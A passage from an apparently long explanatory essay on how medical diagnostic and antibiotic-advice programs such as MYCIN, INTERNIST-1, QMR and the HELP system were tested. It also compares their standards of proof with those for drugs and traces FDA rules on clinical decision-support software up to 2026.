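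The table suggests that timing explains only part of the fall in infections. At the overall 1985 rate, about 32 of the 1,830 patients in 1986 would have developed infections. If only the timing had changed and each row had kept its 1985 rate, about 25 would have. The actual number was 16, because the rate also fell within every row, even among patients who received no antibiotics. Some of that further fall may be due to chance, since the numbers are small.

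Survival figures from the hospital's intensive care unit are even harder to interpret. Its doctors were testing a device that removes carbon dioxide from the blood of patients with severe lung failure, and they used a computer program to standardise how staff managed the breathing machines. Seven of the 21 patients treated with the device survived, as did eight of the 19 treated without it. Earlier reports had put survival in such patients at 15 per cent at best, so the researchers suspected that the computer's advice had helped both groups. The trial could not test this because the program was used for every patient.

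### The HELP antibiotic adviser

HELP's antibiotic adviser did a job closer to MYCIN's, suggesting drugs for infections before the laboratory had reported which ones would work. *Improving Empiric Antibiotic Selection Using Computer Decision-Support* (Evans and colleagues, 1994) describes a two-stage test of the adviser.

In the first, they waited for the laboratory results and checked whether the organisms were susceptible to the suggested drugs. The program's suggestions would have worked against every organism found in 453 of 482 culture results (94 per cent), compared with 369 (77 per cent) for the drugs that doctors had ordered. The MYCIN group had rejected this kind of laboratory standard. It is more defensible with 482 results than with ten patients, because an occasional unforeseeable organism counts equally against the program and the doctors, but it still favours whoever prescribes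 more drugs or broader-spectrum ones.

In the second stage, the researchers assigned doctors at random to periods with and without the adviser. Doctors ordered suitable antibiotics within 12 hours of taking the sample significantly more often when they had the adviser than in the period before. Most liked it, and 88 per cent said they would recommend it to colleagues. Researchers never ran a comparable test of whether MYCIN's advice changed what doctors prescribed.

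The hospital later studied its antibiotic programs over a much longer period. Pestotnik, Classen and colleagues (1996) followed all 162,196 patients discharged between 1988 and 1994, without a control group. *Changes in antibiotic use, adverse events, mortality rates, and costs*, a summary of their results, shows that the share of antibiotics given at the correct time before surgery had reached 99.1 per cent by 1994. Antibiotics' share of the hospital's drug spending fell from 24.8 to 12.9 per cent.

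The summary also describes a fall in the death rate from 3.65 to 2.65 per cent, apparently among patients who received antibiotics. Over the same years, the share of all patients who received antibiotics rose from 31.8 to 53.1 per cent. Many of the additional patients were probably less ill, for example people having routine surgery, and including them would have lowered the death rate even if the programs had saved no lives.

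A more detailed study, *A Computer-Assisted Management Program for Antibiotics and Other Antiinfective Agents* (Evans and colleagues, 1998), compared the 545 patients admitted to a 12-bed intensive care unit during one year of the program's use with the 1,136 admitted in the previous two years. The table converts the study's counts to rates because the earlier period was longer.

| Events per 100 patients | Before the program | With the program |
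|---|---|---|
| Orders for a drug to which the patient had reported an allergy | 12.9 | 6.4 |
| Excessive doses | 35.7 | 16.0 |
| Antibiotics that did not match the laboratory's susceptibility results | 18.1 | 2.2 |
| Adverse events due to the drugs | 2.5 | 0.7 |

All four differences were statistically significant. The program checked for these problems directly, and it is hard to think of another change in the unit that would have cut mismatched antibiotics by almost 90%.

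The evidence on cost and length of stay is much weaker. Evans and colleagues reported that patients who always received the recommended drugs stayed in hospital for an average of 10.0 days, compared with 12.9 days for patients before the program. But patients whose doctors sometimes overrode the recommendations stayed 16.7 days. Doctors probably did this more often for patients with complicated illnesses, so the two groups treated with the program differed from the start, and the researchers' statistical adjustments may not have removed the difference.

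The comparison avoids this problem if it includes both the 203 patients who always received the recommended drugs and the 195 who did not. Together, these patients averaged about 13.3 days in the hospital and a bill of about $35,400, almost the same as the earlier patients' averages of 12.9 days and $35,283. Only the cost of antibiotics and similar drugs was clearly lower, at about $260 per patient instead of $340.

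## Why diagnostic programs and treatments faced different standards of proof

The antibiotic programs at LDS Hospital changed what doctors prescribed, but no study clearly showed that more patients survived because of them. A drug company could not have sold a new antibiotic on such evidence, because since 1962 American law has required well-controlled studies showing that a drug works before it can be sold. Nobody required the same of INTERNIST-1 and its successors. Their builders mostly reported how often a program named the right disease, and QMR went on sale without a trial that measured recoveries or deaths.

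Some of the possible reasons for the difference apply only to diagnosis, while others apply to any program that advises a doctor, including treatment-advice programs such as MYCIN.

### Marking a diagnosis and judging a treatment

A diagnosis often has a right answer that someone can establish independently. Miller and colleagues could check INTERNIST-1's diagnoses against pathologists' reports because a patient's disease was the same whatever the program concluded. The best treatment is harder to establish because it depends on how the patient would have done on each possible drug, and doctors see only one of those outcomes. A randomised trial addresses this problem by comparing groups of patients whose drugs are assigned by chance, so the groups should be alike in other respects.

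This difference affects how easily programs can be tested. Researchers can reuse a stored case with a known disease. They used Friedman and colleagues' 36 cases to test doctors working with Iliad and QMR in the 1990s, and to test DXplain and two chatbots a quarter of a century later. Stored cases are much less useful for comparing treatments, because each record shows only the outcome of the treatment the patient received. The MYCIN group relied on specialists' opinions instead, but in its blinded study the specialists agreed with one another only slightly more often than expected by chance.

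But diagnosis does not always have a clear answer either. In the 1982 test of INTERNIST-1, some syndromes counted as correct because everyone agreed that the patient had them. In the Isabel study, Ramnarayan and colleagues asked which diagnoses a careful doctor ought to consider for a sick child. An autopsy cannot settle that question, so they relied on two paediatric consultants, much as the MYCIN group had relied on its specialists.

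Some treatment decisions, however, are easy to check. Warfarin slows the clotting of blood, and a blood test shows whether a patient's dose has brought clotting into the intended range. Researchers can therefore evaluate a program that calculates warfarin doses almost as objectively as one that names diseases.

Researchers began by measuring accuracy because each diagnosis had a right answer. That doesn't justify measuring accuracy alone, since a pathologist's report can confirm that a program named the right disease but not that anyone benefited.

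### From a suggestion to a recovery

A drug acts directly on the patient's body, but a diagnostic suggestion can help only if the doctor notices it, takes it seriously, confirms it and starts a treatment that works, all in time. Some of the effect is lost at every step, which matters for a trial.

Suppose that 10 per cent of a hospital's patients have a bad outcome, such as death or lasting disability, and that a diagnostic program leads doctors to correct the diagnosis of 5 per cent of all patients, which would be an impressive result. For most of these patients the correction changes little, because they would have recovered anyway, the doctors would have found the disease a few days later, or no good treatment exists. If the correction averts a bad outcome for one in five of them, or 1 per cent of all patients, the rate of bad outcomes falls from 10 to 9 per cent.

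Now suppose that a new treatment cuts the rate from 10 to 7 per cent. Researchers usually want at least an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm if there is none. For a simple comparison of two groups, this requires about the following number of patients in each:

Patients per group = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the rates in the two groups, and 7.85 comes from the chosen power of 80 per cent and significance level of 5 per cent. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference between the rates, halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of patients needed.

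| What the trial compares | Rate without | Rate with | Patients per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment: bad outcomes | 10% | 7% | 1,350 |
| Diagnostic program: bad outcomes | 10% | 9% | 13,500 |
| Diagnostic program that also does some harm: bad outcomes | 10% | 9.5% | 55,000 |
| Diagnostic program: correct diagnoses | 80% | 85% | 900 |

The trial of the diagnostic program needs ten times as many patients as the trial of the treatment. The third row assumes that the program's wrong suggestions cause bad outcomes in 0.5 per cent of patients, which cancels half of the benefit. Researchers prefer to count correct diagnoses because this requires fewer patients. In the last row, doctors are right about 80 per cent of patients without the program and 85 per cent with it, and 900 patients in each group are enough.

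A doctor who learns something from a program during a trial will probably apply it to patients in the comparison group too, which makes the program look less useful than it is. Researchers can avoid this by randomly assigning whole clinics or practices instead of individual patients. But patients at the same clinic tend to resemble one another, so such a trial needs even more patients than the formula suggests.

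These numbers make it understandable that a university group in the 1970s or 1980s did not run such a trial, but they are not evidence that the benefit exists. In a hospital with 20,000 patients a year, a fall in bad outcomes from 10 to 9 per cent would spare 200 people, while a rise from 10 to 11 per cent would harm 200 and be just as hard to detect.

Treatment advice, like a diagnosis, affects a patient only through a doctor's decisions, though the doctor can act on treatment advice at once. In this respect MYCIN, which recommended drugs such as penicillin, was more like INTERNIST-1 than like a drug.

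### Prototypes and products

INTERNIST-1 was a research prototype, and Miller and colleagues wanted the 1982 test to give only "a rough estimate of its clinical acumen." They called for a prospective trial to follow. Drug developers also start in the laboratory and with small groups of volunteers. By that comparison, the 1982 test was an early stage of the same process and did not reflect a lower standard of proof.

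This explanation fits INTERNIST-1 better than the programs that followed. By the early 1990s doctors could buy QMR and three competitors, yet the main comparison of the four, published in 1994, still used written case summaries. A drug would have completed its trials in patients before going on sale. McDonald's reminders, by contrast, ran in a working clinic from the start, and he tested them there.

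Software also changes after its release, whereas a drug remains the same substance. Garg, Adhikari and colleagues (2005), in *Effects of Computerized Clinical Decision Support Systems on Practitioner Performance*, reasonably thought it unrealistic to demand a new trial for every update to a program's knowledge. But this does not explain why diagnostic programs had fewer trials than treatment-advice programs. Knowledge of treatments goes out of date faster than knowledge of symptoms, so repeated testing would be a heavier burden for treatment advice.

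### What a hundred trials measured

Garg's team reviewed the controlled trials of computer advice published up to September 2004. They included only trials that compared care with and without the program, which excluded tests of accuracy alone, such as the one in 1982. They found 100 trials, the earliest from 1973, and called a program successful if at least half of the measured outcomes showed statistically significant improvement.

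| Type of program | Trials | Improved what practitioners did | Improved patients' outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 10 | 4 of 10 | 0 of 5 |
| Reminders for preventive care | 21 | 16 of 21 | 0 of 1 |
| Management of a disease | 40 | 23 of 37 | 5 of 27 |
| Drug dosing and prescribing | 29 | 19 of 29 | 2 of 19 |
| **All** | **100** | **62 of 97** | **7 of 52** |

Only ten of the trials, a tenth of the total, tested diagnostic programs, and these programs had the lowest success rate. But with so few trials, that rate is very uncertain. If the ten were a random sample of possible trials, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12 to 74 per cent.

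Most of the ten also dealt with a narrow problem. Four concerned mental illness, and three concerned chest pain or poor blood supply to the heart. Two of the heart programs succeeded by reducing unnecessary admissions to hospital or coronary care. Another program shortened the time to diagnose a blocked small bowel from 16 hours to one. The trial closest to INTERNIST-1's task, in 1975, studied children admitted to hospital without a clear diagnosis. It measured the time to diagnosis, requests for specialists' opinions and unnecessary laboratory tests, and the program did not meet the reviewers' standard for success. The trial scored 2 out of 10 for the quality of its methods, so it is weak evidence either way.

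Treatment-advice programs also rarely met the standard expected of a drug, which is to improve patients' outcomes. Disease-management and drug programs together did so in 7 of 46 trials, though researchers had looked for this effect much more often than they had with diagnostic programs.

Most of the trials were too small to find a modest benefit. Among those that reported their size, the median number of patients was 488. The largest trial had 12,989 in total, fewer than a trial of the hypothetical diagnostic program would need in a single group. None of the five diagnostic trials succeeded, but because of this problem with size, their results are weak evidence about whether such programs help patients.

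Some of the successes fit the idea that an effect is easier to detect when the advice is closer to the outcome. One program calculated doses of heparin, which prevents clots, for patients receiving clot-dissolving treatment after a heart attack. None of the 25 patients treated with its help had a further heart problem or a stroke, compared with 6 of 26 in the usual-care group. A trial this small can exaggerate an effect, but it could not have detected the 1-point fall in the example.

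Garg and colleagues also found that programs succeeded in 74 per cent of the trials run by their own developers and 28 per cent of the others. Developers may have supplied better training and fitted the program more closely to local work. They may also have judged the results generously or left failures unpublished. The same doubts apply to many tests of diagnostic accuracy, including the 1982 test. Drug companies also test their own drugs, but a regulator examines the results before a drug goes on sale.

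Garg's team concluded that most available programs were not ready for general use if hospitals insisted on large trials showing that the programs improved patients' health. The team suggested it might be reasonable to ask at first only for proof that practitioners perform better, particularly where the measure reflects an accepted standard of care. Later studies could check the effect on patients.

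This compromise works well for a program that reminds doctors to give influenza vaccine. Other trials have shown that the vaccine works, so researchers can infer a benefit by counting vaccinations. McDonald's two-year trial, the only reminder trial in the review to measure patients' health, found no improvement in its main analysis. Patients eligible for influenza or pneumococcal vaccine did have fewer winter admissions and emergency visits, but the researchers looked at this group only afterwards, which makes a chance result more likely.

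The compromise works less well for a diagnostic program. A longer list of possible diseases is not an accepted standard of care, and nobody has shown in advance that adding a disease to the list helps patients. Even a correct diagnosis helps only if it leads to better care. By this reasoning, the case for a lighter standard of proof is weaker for diagnostic programs than for reminders.

The gap in evidence remained in later reviews. Roshanov and colleagues (2011) cite a pooled analysis of randomised trials in which computer reminders improved doctors' adherence to recommended test orders by a median of only 3.8 per cent, though results varied widely between trials. The 2016 review of diagnostic programs such as Isabel and DXplain still found little evidence about their effects on patients.

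### Who answers for bad advice

When INTERNIST-1 was new, nobody knew who would be legally responsible if a program's advice harmed a patient. Miller, Schaffner and Meisel (1985), in *Ethical and Legal Issues Related to the Use of Computer Programs*, asked what legal status such a program had, who should use it, how regulators could tell whether it was safe, and whether it could communicate clearly enough to prevent harmful misunderstandings. They found few, if any, definitive answers.

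What an injured patient would have to prove depended largely on whether the law treated a program as a product or as part of a service. The maker of a defective product can be liable for an injury even if it took reasonable care. A patient who sues a doctor over a service usually has to prove negligence, meaning that the doctor's care fell below a reasonable standard. American courts had decided hardly any cases about medical programs, but lawyers could expect negligence to apply in most such cases, because the doctor used the program as a tool and the patient never bought it.

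That expectation placed most of the responsibility on the doctor. It probably reduced the legal pressure on developers to prove that their programs helped patients, although no one seems to have measured this. The doctor's position was awkward, since a patient might complain that the doctor had followed bad advice or ignored good advice.

Many of the people who built these programs also wanted the doctor to remain in charge. Miller wrote that computer-assisted diagnosis should only supplement a clinician's skill. He later co-wrote a textbook chapter in *Ethics in Biomedical and Health Informatics* (Goodman, Cushman and Miller, 2014), which argued that software should not be allowed to overrule a human decision, because trained people are, so far, the best providers of care.

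### American rules from 1987 to 2026

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) built its rules on the same idea. Since 1976 it has regulated medical devices, which legally include products intended to diagnose disease as well as those intended to treat it, so software could be a device. Watson, Chapman and colleagues (2023), in *FDA regulations and prescription digital therapeutics*, describe a 1987 draft policy that exempted several kinds of software from the requirement to notify the agency before sale. These included programs for teaching or non-clinical research, programs that practitioners made for use in their own practice, and programs that allowed "competent human intervention".

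The last exemption mattered most for diagnostic programs. *Genetic database software as medical devices* quotes the FDA's wording, which required the intervention to come "before any impact on human health occurs". A pacemaker acts on the heart with no doctor in between, so it did not qualify. A program that displayed a list of diseases left the doctor to decide what to do, so QMR appears to have qualified when it went on sale in the early 1990s. MYCIN would probably have qualified too, since a doctor still had to write the prescription.

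The FDA restated the policy in 1989 and began to reconsider it in the 1990s. In 1996, software companies were preparing to meet with the agency without knowing how much it wanted to regulate. In Washington Technology's *FDA Considers Software Regulation* (1996), one industry representative worried that the rules might extend to satellites and modems used in health care. The agency withdrew the policy in 2005 because, according to its *Policy for Device Software Functions and Mobile Medical Applications* (2019), medical software had become too varied and complex for the old document.

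Congress then wrote a version of the exemption into law. The 21st Century Cures Act, enacted on 13 December 2016 according to the FDA, removed some software that advises health professionals from the definition of a device. The software must meet four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images, or signals from laboratory instruments or sensors.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or published guidelines.
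- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It enables the professional to review the basis for a recommendation independently, and its maker does not intend the professional to rely mainly on the software.

The FDA has revised its reading of these conditions several times. It issued its current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, on 29 January 2026. The guidance is not legally binding, but it sets out how the agency intends to apply the law. Software that gives a ranked list of possible diagnoses can meet the third condition, but software that gives one specific diagnosis or treatment does not, because the FDA regards this as directing the professional's judgement. But where only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions, the agency does not intend to enforce the device rules.

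The FDA introduced this last concession, the policy on single recommendations, in January 2026. It had proposed to leave some software alone in its 2019 draft guidance, but dropped those proposals from the final version in 2022. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, thought it unusual that the agency made such large changes in January without first asking for public comment. A day after the first of that month's two revisions, the FDA withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software, according to Sheppard Mullin's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* (2026).

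Two of the FDA's examples resemble the programs of the 1970s. One is software that gives a differential diagnosis based on symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values, and it may name a single disease if the alternatives are highly improbable. The other recommends a particular antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics. The FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules for either, as long as a health professional considers the output.

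INTERNIST-1 might not fit the first example perfectly. It accepted a diagnosis once it led its nearest competitor by 90 points, but a lead of that size did not guarantee that the alternatives were highly improbable. MYCIN's advice on bacterial meningitis would probably make it a device, because doctors must treat the disease quickly and the FDA holds that a professional facing an urgent decision is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation.

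The American rules therefore apply the same criteria to diagnosis and treatment advice: what data the software uses, how urgent the decision is and whether a professional can check the reasoning. Australia has adopted a similar approach. *Where Does Responsibility Lie?* describes an exemption introduced there in 2021 for software not meant to replace a health professional's judgement. The article observes that the clinician's independent role helps shield developers from regulators.

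Even software that counts as a device seldom has to meet the standard for a drug. Watson and colleagues explain that the FDA mostly handles such software through its procedures for devices of low to moderate risk. Under one of these, a company can show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

### How well a doctor can check a program

These exemptions depend on the doctor catching the program's mistakes, which doctors can often do. In the 1994 comparison of four programs, the experts dismissed most of the suggestions as irrelevant, and in Kenya, clinical officers disregarded many of the language model's warnings.

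But the doctor who most needs a program's help may be the least able to judge it. Myers had in mind busy doctors who knew about a disease but failed to think of it. They could still recognise it on a list and check it against the patient. A doctor who has never learned about the disease is much less able to catch the program's mistakes.

The FDA warns of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestion. This bias can lead a doctor to follow wrong advice, or to overlook a problem because the computer gave no warning. The agency considers the risk greater in urgent situations, which is one reason it excludes them from the exemption.

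How a program reasons also affects how easily a user can check its results. A user of INTERNIST-1 could see which findings a diagnosis explained and compare them with the patient's record. Newer software may use statistical methods that even specialists find hard to follow. *Genetic database software as medical devices* cites a concern that such methods are eroding the value of human review, since a reviewer cannot usefully second-guess a result without understanding it. In response to the general problem, the FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language how the software works, what data it relies on and how it performed in validation studies, and that the software point out missing or unexpected patient data. For exempt software, these recommendations concern disclosure and do not set a level of benefit that the studies must show.

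### The harm of a wrong suggestion

A wrong suggestion may do harm even if the doctor only investigates it. Suppose a program suggests a rare disease for 1,000 patients, and 10 of them have it. The doctors order a test that detects all 10 but is also positive in 5 per cent of people without the disease. About 50 patients without the disease will then test positive, five times as many as those who have it. Some of them may have a biopsy or start a treatment they do not need.

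This program did well by the usual measure of accuracy because it listed the right disease for all 10 patients. A more selective program that found eight of them but led to follow-up tests for far fewer people might be better for patients as a whole. That depends on how dangerous the disease is, how well doctors can treat it and how risky the follow-up tests are, none of which the accuracy score includes.

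A wrong suggestion can also mislead a doctor through anchoring, the tendency to keep an early idea when later evidence counts against it. Giving suggestions before the doctor has formed a view may prevent some errors but encourage others. The British trial of early suggestions found a net improvement, but every list in it contained the correct diagnosis, so it could not show what happens when the program misleads a doctor from the start.

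Researchers can measure some of this harm without a huge trial. Ramnarayan and colleagues counted irrelevant diagnoses as well as missed ones. They also scored each participant's list from 0 to 1, giving a 1 only to lists that contained every important diagnosis and nothing else. The average score rose by 0.044 after participants saw Isabel's suggestions, so the useful additions slightly outweighed the useless ones. However, these were written cases, in which nobody had to undergo a test.

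### Testing in stages

Supporters of diagnostic programs could accept that accuracy proves no benefit and still defend accuracy tests as a first step. The MYCIN group had set out nine stages of development, and Miller distinguished tests on artificial cases from tests in real care. Isabel's evaluators planned three studies:

1. They tested the program alone on 99 invented cases and 100 real patients, with a developer entering the findings.
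2. They asked doctors and students to use it on simulated cases.
3. They planned to study its effect on clinicians treating real patients.

This order keeps a program away from patients if it fails on clear written summaries. It also helps researchers locate a fault, because a disappointing result from a single large trial would not show whether the fault lay in the program's knowledge, what users entered or how they read the list.

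Staged testing justifies a modest early test only if the later stages follow. Isabel scored 95 per cent in the first stage, but its effects on doctors and patients, when measured later, were small.

The INTERNIST-1 group went on to develop QMR and did not carry out the prospective trial it had called for in 1982.
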